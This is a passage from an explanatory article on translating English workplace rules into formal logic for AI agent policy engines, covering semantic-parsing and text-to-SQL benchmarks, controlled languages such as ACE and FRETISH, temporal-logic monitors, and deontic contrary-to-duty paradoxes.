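where p is a combination's share of the training data, q is its share of the test data, and the sum runs over all combinations. If the two sets have the same combinations in the same proportions, D is 0. If they have none in common, D is 1. The small exponent on p means that a combination has to be absent from training, and not just rare, to make much difference. Suppose there are only two combinations, each making up half of the test. If one of them makes up 10% of the training data, D is 0.04. If it never occurs in training, D jumps to 0.46.

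D was about 0.7 in the hardest divisions of CFQ. Three kinds of neural network, each trained on about 96,000 questions, scored 97% to 99% on a random division but only 15% to 19% on these. The most common error was to leave out part of the question. For "Which female Spanish film producer was M3's spouse?", the best system left out "female".

The formulas in *COGS: A Compositional Generalization Challenge Based on Semantic Interpretation* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) come closest to the kind Montague studied. In the training sentences, "hedgehog" appears only as a subject, as in "A hedgehog ate the cake", but the test includes "The baby liked the hedgehog". Phrases like "the cake on the plate" appear only as objects in training and as subjects in the test. Networks scored 96% to 99% on familiar kinds of sentence and 16% to 35% on new kinds, and they did worse on new structures than on familiar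 words in new positions. Kim and Linzen point out that rule-based systems such as Boxer generalize to such sentences by design.

Part of the difficulty came from notation. COGS numbers each variable by the position of its word in the sentence, and a system has to reproduce the expected formula exactly. *ReCOGS* (2023) found that three incidental details of this notation greatly affected scores. A low score therefore does not always mean a model got the sentence's meaning wrong.

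More recent models do much better on some of these tests. Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, trained two small language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on the benchmarks' example pairs. The models scored 81% to 82% on COGS and 79% to 81% on the hard divisions of CFQ, but only 12% and 18% on SCAN's longer commands. Further training that rewarded the models for the whole output, instead of correcting them symbol by symbol, raised most scores by a few points and both SCAN scores to 23%. Without this further training, the models' wrong answers often reproduced structures common in the training data, much like the wrong Advising queries eight years earlier.

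Specialized systems have nearly solved the artificial tests. *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025) reports 99.6% on SCAN for a model that receives a description of SCAN's grammar along with the command. *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality ?* (2025) notes that near-perfect methods need either extra training data or unusual designs that nobody has shown to work beyond such benchmarks.

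Fu and Liu's 2024 models are tiny compared with the leading models of late 2026. A leading model could probably write a short program that carries out any SCAN command. Its score on the old benchmarks would be hard to interpret, because the test questions have been public for years and may be in its training data.

The lesson for a company is to test a translator on new kinds of rules as well as new sentences. Success on a hundred rules of the form "Every X must be approved by a Y" is almost no evidence that the translator can handle "Every deletion of a customer record must be approved by a manager who did not request it." If it falls back on the familiar pattern, it drops the last clause, and managers can approve their own requests. This error weakens the rule, and probably nobody will complain. Dropping a condition from the "if" part of the rule makes it stricter. If "customer" disappears,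 deleting any record needs approval, which employees will soon notice.

### Larger and messier databases

A large benchmark can still be too simple. WikiSQL has 80,654 questions, which a program generated from templates and people then rephrased. Finegan-Dollak and colleagues found that over half of its queries follow a single pattern, which returns one column from the rows where another column has a given value. WikiSQL has 488 query patterns in total, while ATIS has 751 across only 5,280 questions. Each WikiSQL query uses one table, whereas the average ATIS query refers to tables more than six times.

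Later benchmarks moved closer to real work. Spider (2018) tests a system on databases that were not in its training data (*Recent Advances in Text-to-SQL*, 2022). BIRD (2023) has messier data, such as lap times stored as text, and often requires outside knowledge. Spider 2.0 (2024) uses databases as large as those in companies. In its version for the Snowflake database system, the average database has 812 columns and the average reference query is 162 words and symbols long.

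Scores fell with each step. Fangyu Lei and colleagues, who introduced Spider 2.0, reported that an agent based on OpenAI's o1-preview solved 21.3% of its tasks, compared with 91.2% on Spider and 73.0% on BIRD. That model is two years old, so the 21.3% is weak evidence of what is possible now. Still, the score was about 70 points lower on Spider 2.0 than on Spider, which tests the same task, so anyone who had relied on the Spider score would have badly misjudged how well the technology would work in a company.

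In a real company, the facts behind the deletion rule may be spread over many tables, with the deletion recorded in one system, the approval in another, and the list of who was a manager that day in a third. A translator that does well with a dozen clearly named predicates may pick the wrong column out of 812, such as the employee's current job title instead of their title on the day of the approval. The company can avoid much of this problem by writing a small schema for its rules, if someone links the schema's predicates to the right columns.

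### Errors in the reference answers

All of these scores depend on the reference answers being right. Jin, Zhu and two colleagues checked those answers in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026). An AI agent ran queries on each database and flagged suspicious examples. Human experts reviewed everything it flagged, then looked for the same mistakes elsewhere. They found errors in 263 of 498 examples (52.8%) from BIRD's smaller development set, and in 76 of the 121 Spider 2.0-Snow examples with public reference queries (62.8%). An earlier audit by the company Arcwise had found errors in 161 of the BIRD examples.

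In both benchmarks, the most common problem was that annotators misunderstood the data, which affected about 58% of the faulty examples. One database had a column that distinguishes schools from school districts, but the annotators had labelled it as not useful, so their queries about schools ignored it. Other queries did not match the question. Some used BETWEEN, which includes both end values, when the question excluded them. Some annotators did not know facts about the subject, such as that "K-12" includes kindergarten or that a Formula 1 driver listed as "+1 Lap" finished the race.

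About a quarter of the faulty examples were ambiguous. For example, one question asked for the "doctor's diagnosis" when two tables had a column called Diagnosis. Jin and Zhu count these as errors too, so the 62.8% is not the share of reference queries that are wrong.

To see how much the errors matter, they randomly sampled 100 BIRD examples, corrected the 48 that had errors, and ran 16 open-source systems on both versions. CHESS rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to a tie for first. The former leader, Contextual-SQL, fell to seventh, and the second-place system fell to eleventh. The correlation between the old and new rankings was only 0.32, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. With 100 questions, each is worth one percentage point, so small differences between neighbours in either ranking mean little, but CHESS's 19-point rise is large enough to be meaningful.

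CHESS had often been right where the reference was wrong. For 12 of the questions on which it gained credit, the researchers had changed only the reference query, and in 11 of them its original answer matched the corrected query. Another system, SFT CodeS-15B, lost credit on two questions because it had counted some items more than once, as the annotators had.

A company that compares translators on its own rules could have the same problem. If the expert who wrote the reference formulas mistakenly read "refunds over $500" as including a refund of exactly $500, a translator that gets the boundary right will score lower on that rule than one that makes the same mistake. When a translator disagrees with the reference, someone should therefore check both.

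Ordinary quality control may not be enough to prevent such errors. Two people annotated BIRD independently and an expert reviewed the results, but about half of the examples that Jin and Zhu checked were still faulty. An AI reviewer can help at little cost. The one Jin and Zhu used cost 44 cents per BIRD example, and the experts confirmed 83% of its warnings, but it missed 23 of the 161 errors that Arcwise had already found.

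## Controlled languages: rules written so that a computer can parse them

The translators described so far accept any English sentence and try to work out its meaning. A *controlled natural language* shifts that work to the writer, who must use only constructions whose grammar and meaning the language's designers have fixed. In the strictest of these languages, every permitted sentence translates into exactly one formula, which a program can derive without guessing or training examples.

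Companies restricted their English long before computers could parse it. *A Survey and Classification of Controlled Natural Languages* (Kuhn, 2015) counts 100 controlled versions of English since 1930, and the early ones were for human readers. In 1971 the machinery maker Caterpillar introduced one with about 800 to 1,000 words, so that mechanics abroad could read its manuals. Caterpillar dropped it in 1982, partly because it could not make its writers follow the rules. A parser enforces the rules by rejecting any sentence outside the grammar.

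### Attempto Controlled English

Attempto Controlled English (ACE), first presented in 1996, reads like slightly stiff English. Its parser turns each text into one of Kamp's discourse representation structures, a notational variant of predicate logic. Attempto's *ACE 6.7 Interpretation Rules* settle most of the ambiguities that came up earlier:

| Construction | ACE's rule | Effect |
|---|---|---|
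| "every" and "a" in one sentence | The one that comes first governs the other | "Every office keeps a server" allows a different server for each office |
| "and" mixed with "or" | "And" binds more tightly, unless a comma stands before it | In the refund rule, a fault report is enough by itself |
| "that …" after a list | It describes only the nearest noun | "Logs and backups that are older than 90 days" includes this morning's logs |
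| "with …" after a noun | It describes the verb | "The agent may delete a record with a backup" is not limited to records that have backups |
| "it" | It refers to the latest suitable noun that is not the subject of the same verb | "If a backup differs from the original, the agent must delete it" means deleting the original |

Some of these choices are arbitrary, and the last one could be disastrous for a company that wanted to get rid of faulty backups. The ACE parser therefore shows the writer its interpretation as a paraphrase. *Attempto Controlled English (ACE)*, an early paper on the language, gives the example of a customer who enters a card and a personal code at a cash machine (SM), followed by the sentence "If it is not valid then SM rejects the card." The paraphrase replaces "it" with "[the personal code]", using brackets to mark the substitution. A writer who meant the card has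 to reword the sentence.

The deletion rule needs only a hyphen, to make "customer-record" a single noun:

Every deletion of a customer-record must be approved by a manager.

Fuchs, Kaljurand and Kuhn (2009), in *Discourse Representation Structures for ACE 6.5*, list the structure for each kind of ACE phrase. Put together and rewritten in the notation used so far, the structures for this sentence give:

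∀d ∀r ((Deletion(d) ∧ CustomerRecord(r) ∧ Of(d, r)) → □∃m(Manager(m) ∧ Approve(m, d)))

The box □ stands for "must". As in the handwritten formula, ∀ applies to the record. Because "every" comes before "a manager", the managers can differ. A company that wants the same manager to approve every deletion can write "There is a manager that approves every deletion of a customer-record."

An editor who dislikes the passive could also give the rule that reading by accident, by changing it to "A manager must approve every deletion of a customer-record." Most readers would see no difference, but "a manager" now comes first, so the rule requires the same manager to approve every deletion.

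The schema has to supply some of the meaning that ACE leaves undefined. ACE represents "of" as the same relation in "deletion of a record" and "dog of Mary", so somebody has to add that a deletion of a record is an action that deletes it. Somebody also has to supply the logic of "must", because ACE represents the word with a box operator but doesn't define everything that follows from it. Kuhn gives this as one reason why ACE falls short of the highest level of precision.

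ACE distinguishes "A manager does not approve the deletion" from "A manager does not provably approve the deletion", which is useful for audit logs. The second sentence is true whenever the available facts don't establish an approval, and audit programs commonly treat a missing entry the same way.

### Languages for requirements and business rules

Engineers often want something simpler than ACE. Mavin, Wilkinson and colleagues, in *EARS (Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax)*, kept to English because rewriting requirements in another notation can introduce errors of its own. All four worked at Rolls-Royce. They reduced requirements to a few templates, which Glinz, in *Requirements Engineering I*, illustrates with examples from aircraft. Here are the same templates with rules for an AI agent:

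| Use | Example |
|---|---|
| Always in force | The policy engine shall log every request. |
| Event | **When** a manager approves a deletion, the policy engine shall log the time. |
| State | **While** the database is offline, the policy engine shall block deletions. |
| Something goes wrong | **If** the approval log is unreadable, **then** the policy engine shall block deletions. |
| Optional feature | **Where** the system includes a backup service, the policy engine shall test it daily. |

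The deletion rule could become "If an agent requests the deletion of a customer record without a manager's approval, then the policy engine shall block the deletion." The template requires the writer to name the system that has to act, which the original rule leaves out. But EARS fixes only the frame of the sentence, and the writer can fill the slots with any English, including all the ambiguities described in earlier sections, so the template alone does not produce a formula.

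FRET, a free tool from NASA, goes further. Its language, FRETISH, has these fields:

```
scope  condition  component  shall  timing  response
```

The scope is the system mode in which the requirement holds, such as start-up. The condition is what triggers the requirement, the component is the part of the system responsible for meeting it, and the timing can be "always", "immediately", "after 15 minutes" and so on. Only the component, "shall" and the response are compulsory. *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2025) describes how FRET reduces each requirement to a key that combines its types of scope, condition and timing. There are eight types of scope, three of condition and ten of timing, which gives up to 240 keys. FRET uses the key to build a formula in temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" to ordinary logic. According to *Plenty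 to FRET About* (2026), which applies the tool to a robot that helps people dress, FRETISH now also has a field for probability.

A version of the deletion rule in FRETISH is:

```
PolicyEngine shall always satisfy (customerRecordDeleted => managerApproved)
```

This requirement is unambiguous, but it omits part of the rule. FRETISH has no ∀ or ∃, so the requirement contains two variables that are each true or false at a given moment, and it doesn't connect the approval to a particular deletion. If a manager approves the deletion of one record and the agent deletes another, the requirement may still be satisfied. Whoever writes the code that sets managerApproved has to prevent this, and the FRETISH parser can't check that code.

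Farrell and colleagues met the same limit in practice. For an inspection rover, they used stand-in variables in seven of the 28 requirements and added the quantifiers by hand after FRET translated them. For an aircraft engine controller, they imitated "every sensor" with a naming convention. They also found mode changes awkward to describe. In a third project, on a hospital ventilator, they formalized 121 of 142 requirements and could not express some of the others in FRETISH.

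The engine controller project also shows what such a language is useful for. Collins Aerospace supplied 14 requirements in ordinary English. After talking with its engineers and studying the test cases, the researchers added 28 more detailed requirements under these, for a total of 42. The industrial partners said that FRET's diagrams and explanations helped them see their system in new ways. However, the researchers were experienced in formal methods, so the results are weak evidence of how well an office manager could use FRETISH.

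SBVR is a standard for business rules from the Object Management Group, an industry consortium. Its Structured English marks terms, names, verbs and keywords in different colours and styles. EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organization, has guidance on using it to write rules about aviation data, with keywords such as "Each" in orange. The colours show which words have an agreed definition, which would help with "deletion" and "approved". The grammar is looser than ACE's. Kuhn notes that SBVR defines "a" as universal or existential "depending on context", and that the scope of quantifiers can remain ambiguous. The deletion rule would therefore still have both readings.

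Logical English, which the logician Robert Kowalski and colleagues designed largely with laws and contracts in mind, takes its form from logic programming. The writer first declares sentence patterns such as "a person approves a deletion", then combines them into rules:

```
a deletion is permitted
if the deletion is of a customer record
and a person approves the deletion
and the person is a manager.
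```

"A person" introduces a variable and "the person" refers back to it, so the language doesn't need pronouns. The parser matches the declared patterns and needs hardly any English grammar. But the writer has to think in conditions and conclusions, and turn "must be approved" into a statement about what is permitted.

### Four scales

Kuhn's survey rates every language from 1 to 5 on four scales. Precision is how far the text alone determines the meaning. Expressiveness is the range of things a writer can state. Naturalness is how much the text resembles ordinary English. Simplicity depends on how many pages a complete description of the language would take. A language that needs one page gets a 5, one that needs up to ten pages gets a 4, and English gets a 1 because nobody can describe it completely.

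| Language | Precision | Expressiveness | Naturalness | Simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| SBVR Structured English | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| ACE | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Aristotle's syllogisms in English | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Predicate logic | 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Propositional logic | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

Syllogisms, with sentences such as "Every A is a B", are perfectly precise and natural, but they cannot relate two things, so they cannot express who approved what. ACE has the same expressiveness rating as predicate logic and is far more natural, but it has a longer definition, which someone has to learn.

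Across the 100 languages, precision has a rank correlation of −0.66 with expressiveness and −0.67 with naturalness, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings. More precise languages thus tend to be less expressive and less natural, though not always; ACE is an exception. These figures count every language equally, including some that hardly anyone used.

*When Prompt Engineering Meets Software Engineering* (2025) introduces CNL-P, a controlled language for instructions to language models. On the same scales, the paper rates CNL-P 5 for expressiveness, 4 for naturalness and 4 for simplicity, but only 3 for precision. By Kuhn's definition, translating a language with a precision of 3 into logic still takes heuristics, background knowledge or questions to the user. That may be fine for a prompt, which a language model will interpret anyway, but a policy engine needs a precision of 4 or 5.

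### How well people read and write controlled English

*How to Evaluate Controlled Natural Languages* (Kuhn, 2009) describes an experiment in which 15 people with no expertise in formal languages saw simple diagrams of people and objects, with arrows for relations such as seeing or buying. They judged which of 40 ACE sentences were true of the diagrams. They received almost no explanation of ACE, but 85% of their decisions were correct, compared with 50% for guessing.

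Participants made most of their mistakes on a few sentences. Many rejected a true sentence with "or", apparently because "and" would have described the picture better. They also had trouble with an if-then sentence whose "if" part was false, and with "nothing but". In ACE, "Kim approves nothing but refunds" is true if Kim has never approved anything, but people tend to assume that Kim has approved at least one refund. All three constructions are common in rules.

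*Verifiable Source Code Documentation in Controlled Natural Language* (Kuhn and Bergel, 2013) compared ACE with two formal notations for describing software, Prolog and SOUL. Twenty graduates and advanced students of software engineering spent up to ten minutes learning each notation and then judged ten statements about a diagram. On average, they judged 9.0 correctly with ACE, 7.1 with Prolog and 6.1 with SOUL, and they needed about 9 minutes in total with ACE and 12 with the others. This is good evidence that controlled English is easier to read than a formal notation, even for people who program. However, the statements were short and the diagrams showed all the relevant facts.

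Writing is harder. Kuhn and Bergel report two earlier tests of AceWiki, a website with an editor for ACE sentences, in which 26 people, mostly students, wrote statements without any training. They produced a correct and sensible statement every five to six minutes, but about a fifth of their statements were wrong or made no sense. In *How Easy is it to Learn a Controlled Natural Language* (2014), six people wrote about acids in another controlled language, in ten-minute sessions. They wrote between 3 and 30 sentences, and all but one produced a simple but usable description. Six people are too few for firm conclusions, and a safety rule leaves less room for error than a description of acids.

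Correct sentences can still be hard to read. When Kuhn and Bergel documented a graphics program called Mondrian in ACE, some of their questions had too many clauses with "that", so they shortened them by defining new relations, such as "method of". One of their rules was that no method of the component Shapes uses the component Layouts. An automated reasoner later found a method that did, and the programmers corrected it.

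### Ordinary words with a fixed meaning

The main objection to controlled English is that its greatest strength, its resemblance to ordinary English, can mislead. People who have never seen ∃ know that they cannot read a formula containing it, but they may assume they understand a sentence of ACE even when its formal meaning differs from what its writer intended.

Suppose the office manager writes, "A deletion of a customer-record must be approved by a manager," meaning that every deletion needs approval. This works in ordinary English, but in ACE "a" always means "there is at least one." The ACE manual warns that "A cat is an animal" means only that some cat is an animal. Likewise, the manager's sentence requires approval only for some deletion, not for every deletion.

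FRETISH has a similar trap. One of the rover's requirements is "Rover shall always satisfy battery > 0". If the writer forgets "always", the sentence still reads like a standing requirement, but FRET treats a missing timing as "eventually". A rover whose battery was charged once and then went flat would comply. In the four projects that Farrell and colleagues describe, 66 of the 211 formalized requirements had either no timing or "eventually", so writers often encounter this default.

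Supporters reply that the writer does not have to memorize every rule, because the software can show how it interpreted a sentence. If a paraphrase begins "There is a deletion of a customer-record such that …", the office manager will probably notice the problem. FRET draws a diagram of when the requirement applies and can simulate it on sample sequences of events.

The paraphrase works well against mistakes about "a" or "it", because it uses different words for them. It works less well for "or" and "nothing but", which it may repeat. Kuhn raised this problem with an experiment on Rabbit, another controlled language. The experiment asked people to choose the right paraphrase of a sentence, but they could misunderstand the sentence and its paraphrase in the same way, so Kuhn used diagrams instead. For the deletion rule, the log with Ana and Ben would serve the same purpose as a diagram.

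### Letting a language model do the rewriting

A language model can now do the part that people find hardest, which is rewriting the rule in the controlled language. The rule's author then reads the result and corrects it if necessary, and an ordinary parser converts it into a formula.

The evidence for this arrangement is encouraging but thin. *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (2025), which develops the probability field for FRETISH, reports that models in one project produced significantly more accurate formulas by going through FRETISH than by writing temporal logic directly. It gives no figures for that project, but cites another study in which structured intermediate steps made translations 18% to 43% more correct. The method's safety depends on human reviewers noticing bad rewritings, and neither result measures how often they would.

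The parser removes some kinds of error completely. It cannot misplace the arrow, swap the manager and the deletion, or translate the same sentence differently from one run to the next. If the model writes a sentence outside the grammar, the parser rejects it and the model can try again.

Other errors occur in the rewriting step instead. If the original rule requires "a manager who did not request it" and the model drops those words, the parser will correctly translate the weaker rule. The reviewer has a fair chance of catching this, because a missing clause is easier to see in a sentence than in a formula. The reviewer can also spot a wrong predicate, such as "revoke" for "delete", if they know how the schema defines the two words.

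The worst case is a sentence that the model and the reviewer both read as ordinary English but the parser interprets differently. Language models learn from ordinary English, where "A deletion must be approved by a manager" is a normal way to state a general rule. The parser accepts the sentence, and the reviewer sees nothing wrong. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), which tests models on formal proofs, does not use controlled English for a related reason. Controlled English is in effect a formal language, so a model would need its entire definition to write valid sentences. Even if the prompt includes that definition, a company would be wise to have the software flag risky constructions, such as a rule that begins with "A" or a FRETISH requirement without a timing.

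Rewriting can also expose an ambiguity. A model that has to avoid the wording "All contractors may not open payroll files" must choose between "No contractor may open a payroll file" and "Not every contractor may open a payroll file". An office manager can tell these two apart without knowing any logic, but only if the model shows both.

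## Time, obligation and exceptions in the target logic

Even a perfect translator will produce a bad formula if the target logic cannot express the rule. The first formula for the deletion rule was in ordinary predicate logic:

∀d ∀r ((Deletes(d, r) ∧ CustomerRecord(r)) → ∃m (Manager(m) ∧ Approved(m, d)))

This formula doesn't require the approval to come before the deletion. It describes a company that always obeys the rule, so it doesn't help decide what to do after a violation. It also allows no exceptions, and most real rules have some.

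### Approval before deletion

Amir Pnueli brought linear temporal logic (LTL) into computer science in 1977 to describe how programs behave over time. An LTL formula is true or false of a *trace*, which is a sequence of moments with a list of the facts that hold at each one. LTL adds these operators to "and", "or", "not" and "if":

| Operator | Meaning |
|---|---|
| G p | p is true now and at every later moment |
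| F p | p is true now or at some later moment |
| p U q | q becomes true at some point, and p is true until then |
| O p | p is true now or was true at some earlier moment ("once") |
| p S q | q was true at some point, and p has been true ever since |

For a deletion d, the rule becomes:

G(delete(d) → O approve(d))

Here delete(d) is true at the moment the agent carries out the deletion, and approve(d) is true at the moment a manager approves it. Basic LTL has no ∀, so each deletion needs its own copy of the formula. A program can create the copy when it first encounters the deletion.

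A *monitor* is a program that evaluates such a formula as events happen. This is what it would compute for two deletions:

| Time | Event | O approve(d1) | O approve(d2) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Ana approves d1 | true | false | no violation |
| 10:05 | The agent carries out d1 | true | false | no violation |
| 10:10 | The agent carries out d2 | true | false | violation |
| 10:15 | Ana approves d2 | true | true | too late to help |

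The predicate logic formula is true of the finished log because a manager eventually approved both deletions, but the LTL formula is false. If the monitor runs before each action, a policy engine can block d2 at 10:10.

The monitor stores one true-or-false value per deletion and updates it at every event, so it doesn't have to search the whole log each time. O approve(d) is true at an event if a manager approves d at that event, or if O approve(d) was true at the previous event.

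This also means that O approve(d) can never become false again. Suppose Ana approves d3 at 11:00, learns that the customer has a pending complaint, and withdraws her approval at 11:10. The agent can still delete the record at 11:20. To prevent this, the company needs the operator S ("since"):

G(delete(d) → (¬withdraw(d) S approve(d)))

Now the agent may delete the record only if a manager has approved the deletion and nobody has withdrawn the approval since. If Ana later approves it again, the deletion becomes permissible again. The formula still accepts an approval from two years ago. Metric temporal logic can exclude that by attaching a time limit to an operator, such as "once in the last 24 hours".

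Many tools offer only operators about the present and future, such as G, F and U. They can express the original rule too, but less readably. Cosler, Hahn and colleagues (2023), in *nl2spec*, give a formula for "If b holds at some point, a has to hold somewhere beforehand", which for the deletion rule would be:

F delete(d) → (¬delete(d) U (approve(d) ∧ ¬delete(d)))

In words, if the deletion ever happens, it happens only after approval. An office manager would find this version harder to check. FRET's templates avoid the problem because they can produce formulas about the past as well as the future, as Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) note in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*.

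LTL in its original form is also defined over traces that never end, so no log of finite length can violate "The agent must eventually notify the customer", because the agent might still do it later. Under LTLf, a variant for finite traces, the rule is broken if the session ends without a notification. Dantas and colleagues use LTLf to define safety for AI agents, since an agent's plan is a finite list of actions.

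### Translating English into temporal logic

Researchers usually test a translator by checking whether its formula is equivalent to a reference formula, meaning that the two are true of exactly the same traces. A program can always decide equivalence for LTL, but not for predicate logic.

Cosler and colleagues asked five experts for sentences that would be hard for a neural network to translate, and collected 36. OpenAI's Codex, a model from 2022, translated 44.4% of them correctly when its prompt contained two worked examples. Adding four of the 36 sentences to the prompt raised this to 58.3%, but the test still included those four. The main purpose of their system was to make errors easier to fix. It showed which piece of the formula came from which words, so that a user could correct one piece without rewriting the whole formula.

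Other researchers simplified the task by replacing the statements within each sentence with placeholders. In *NL2TL*, Chen, Gandhi and colleagues (2023) published 28,000 pairs of sentences and formulas and trained a translator on versions simplified this way. "You have an apple until you eat it" becomes "prop1 until prop2", so the translator only has to handle "until".

*Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) shows how much of the task is left out when a translator is given placeholders for the propositions. With the placeholders supplied, the NL2TL translator got 100% on the paper's three new collections of sentences. When a system built around NL2TL also had to find the propositions in the sentence and match them to a list of possible actions and objects, accuracy fell to between 46% and 60%. In one warehouse example, the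 system had to recognize that dropping off "the long chair" meant deliver(bench, loading_dock). Small language models did the matching, but a translator of company rules has to solve the same problem whenever someone writes "wipe the client's file" instead of "delete the customer record".

Repetitive test data also partly explains the 100%, since all the sentences came from 43 templates. In *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026) generated 1,475 formulas, most of them at random, and turned each into several English sentences. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, translated 69% of the sentences correctly. Accuracy fell as the formulas became more complex, while sentence length mattered much less. The same model scored 48% on a version of the test about a robot moving between coloured regions.

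Most wrong translations are valid formulas, so a syntax check misses them. In the tests of *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), a translator that combines a neural network with grammar constraints, 93.7% of the outputs were well formed but only 27.8% had the right meaning.

The newest models do better. In *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026) tested two of them once each, alongside their own small classifier, which can run on a robot. The classifier chooses each part of the formula from a list of options, so its output is always well formed.

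| Test | Sentences | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Small classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot errands | 678 | 91.0% | 88.5% | 80.0% |
| Coloured regions, complex formulas | 1,992 | 74.0% | 73.3% | 66.3% |
| Commands for a mine rover | 599 | 97.2% | 96.2% | 95.4% |

The middle row uses a different selection of sentences from Bayat and colleagues' data, and different prompts, so the rise from 48% to 74% is only a rough sign of progress. The classifier, unlike the two large models, had training data for each test. Its result on the rover commands suggests that a company whose rules follow a few known patterns doesn't need the largest model.

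Some of the remaining errors are probably in the tests. *NeuroSTAR* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026) examined four common collections and removed nearly half of the entries for problems including wrong reference formulas, ambiguity, and test sentences that also appeared in the training data. One ambiguous instruction told a robot to go first to one place, then to another and stay there. The reference formula allowed the robot to visit the second place before the first, as long as it later visited both in the right order. If a company translated "First get a manager's approval, then delete the record" in the same way, it would get F(approve ∧ F delete). An agent could satisfy this formula by deleting the record, getting approval, and deleting the record again after someone had restored it.

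Saha and colleagues' system, NeuroSTAR, uses language models to write several formulas, then finds traces that some of the formulas accept and others reject. It uses separate language model calls to check whether the English allows each trace, and the translators revise their formulas accordingly. Removing the ambiguous sentences from two collections improved scores more than using NeuroSTAR did. It raised the scores of an ordinary prompt with five examples from 86.2% to 93.4% on one collection and from 76.5% to 97.4% on the other. NeuroSTAR scored 96.4% and 100% on the cleaned collections.

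NeuroSTAR was also tested on 108 sections of Virginia's driving code. These sections average 273 words, while the sentences in one of the usual collections average 9. The first attempts of NeuroSTAR's four translators were all equivalent to one another for 25% of the sections, compared with 87% of the sentences in that collection. The code had no reference formulas, so people looked at one trace that each final formula forbids and judged whether it breaks the law. The trace did break the law for 89 of the 106 formulas reviewed.

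This check can't detect a formula that is too weak, because it doesn't test what the formula allows. Virginia requires drivers to pull over as quickly as conditions permit when an emergency vehicle approaches with its lights and siren on, and to stay there until it has passed. NeuroSTAR's formula translates "as quickly as conditions permit" as F, which means "eventually". A driver could therefore ignore the ambulance, park at the roadside twenty minutes later, and still satisfy the formula.

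### What to do after a violation

Suppose the company adds a second rule: "If a record is deleted without approval, it must be restored within an hour." Philosophers call this a *contrary-to-duty obligation*, because it applies only after someone has broken another rule. In metric temporal logic it is:

G((delete(d) ∧ ¬O approve(d)) → F≤1h restore(d))

If an engineer joins this to the first rule with "and", the second rule adds nothing. Any trace that obeys the first rule contains no unapproved deletions, so it automatically obeys the second. A program that generates test cases from the combined formula would never generate an unapproved deletion, so it would never test whether the restore procedure works.

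A possible fix is to add a symbol for "ought" to the logic. *Standard deontic logic* has one, written OB. OB(p) means that p is true in every ideal world, where an ideal world is one in which everybody does what they should. If OB(p) and OB(p → q) are both true, so is OB(q). OB(p) and OB(¬p) can never both be true.

In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm found four ordinary sentences that this logic cannot handle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Bit More on Chisholm's Paradox* lists them: Jones ought to go and help his neighbours; it ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming; if he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming; and he doesn't go. The sentences seem consistent, and none seems to follow from the others.

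The company's two rules lead to the same problem once the company adds that an approved deletion must not be reversed. Suppose the agent has carried out deletion d17. Let *a* mean that a manager approved the deletion beforehand, and *r* that someone restores the record within an hour.

1. The deletion should have had approval: OB(a)
2. It ought to be that if the deletion had approval, nobody restores the record: OB(a → ¬r)
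3. If the deletion did not have approval, someone ought to restore the record: ¬a → OB(r)
4. The deletion did not have approval: ¬a

Lines 1 and 2 give OB(¬r), so nobody should restore the record, but lines 3 and 4 give OB(r), so somebody should. The logic does not allow both, so the set is inconsistent, although the company's instructions are clear.

Lines 2 and 3 put OB in different places. Making them match removes the inconsistency but makes one of the two lines redundant. If line 3 becomes OB(¬a → r), it follows from line 1 alone, because a is true in every ideal world, which makes any if-then statement that starts with ¬a true there as well. By the same reasoning, OB(¬a → the company publishes the record) is also true. If line 2 becomes a → OB(¬r) instead, it follows from line 4, because its "if" part is false.

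The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* groups the proposed repairs by what they change. Some change the obligation operator so that OB(r | ¬a) means that r is true in the best of the worlds where a is false. There is then no contradiction, because the best worlds overall contain an approval and no restored record, while the best worlds without an approval contain a restored record. But these logics usually don't allow the inference from OB(r | ¬a) and ¬a to OB(r), so the company needs a further principle to determine what the agent should do now.

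Others replace the arrow with a stronger "if" that is not automatically true when its first part is false. Line 2 can then be written as a ⇒ OB(¬r) without following from line 4.

A third kind of repair adds time to the logic. Before the deletion, the agent ought to get approval and leave the record deleted afterwards. Once the agent has deleted the record without approval, the best remaining option is to restore the record. This works well for the deletion rules, because the violation comes before the remedy. It doesn't work for "No customer records may be on laptops. If there are any, they must be encrypted," because both obligations apply at the same time, for as long as the record is on the laptop.

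None of the repairs is generally accepted. In *Chisholm's Paradox and Conditional Oughts*, Saint Croix and Thomason argue that the paradox has no single solution because it combines several separate problems, including how "ought" depends on context and how to formalize a conditional "ought".

A company that only wants to monitor its agents can avoid most of this by checking each rule separately. In the earlier log, the monitor reports a violation of the first rule at 10:10 and starts a one-hour clock for the second. If nobody has restored the record by 11:10, it reports another violation. Ana's late approval at 10:15 doesn't stop the clock. The company may well want it to, but the English rule leaves this open. An agent that has to reason about its duties, for example to plan what to do after a mistake, needs more than separate monitors. It needs a logic in which "someone has broken this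 rule" can be true without contradiction.

### "Except where the law requires erasure"

The company's lawyers now add an exception: no approval is necessary where the law requires erasure. If legal(d) means that the law requires deletion d, one more condition is enough:

G((delete(d) ∧ ¬legal(d)) → (¬withdraw(d) S approve(d)))

"Unless" occurs in 22.6% of the sections of the driving code and "except" in 30.2%. Saha and colleagues found that NeuroSTAR correctly turned such clauses into negated conditions.

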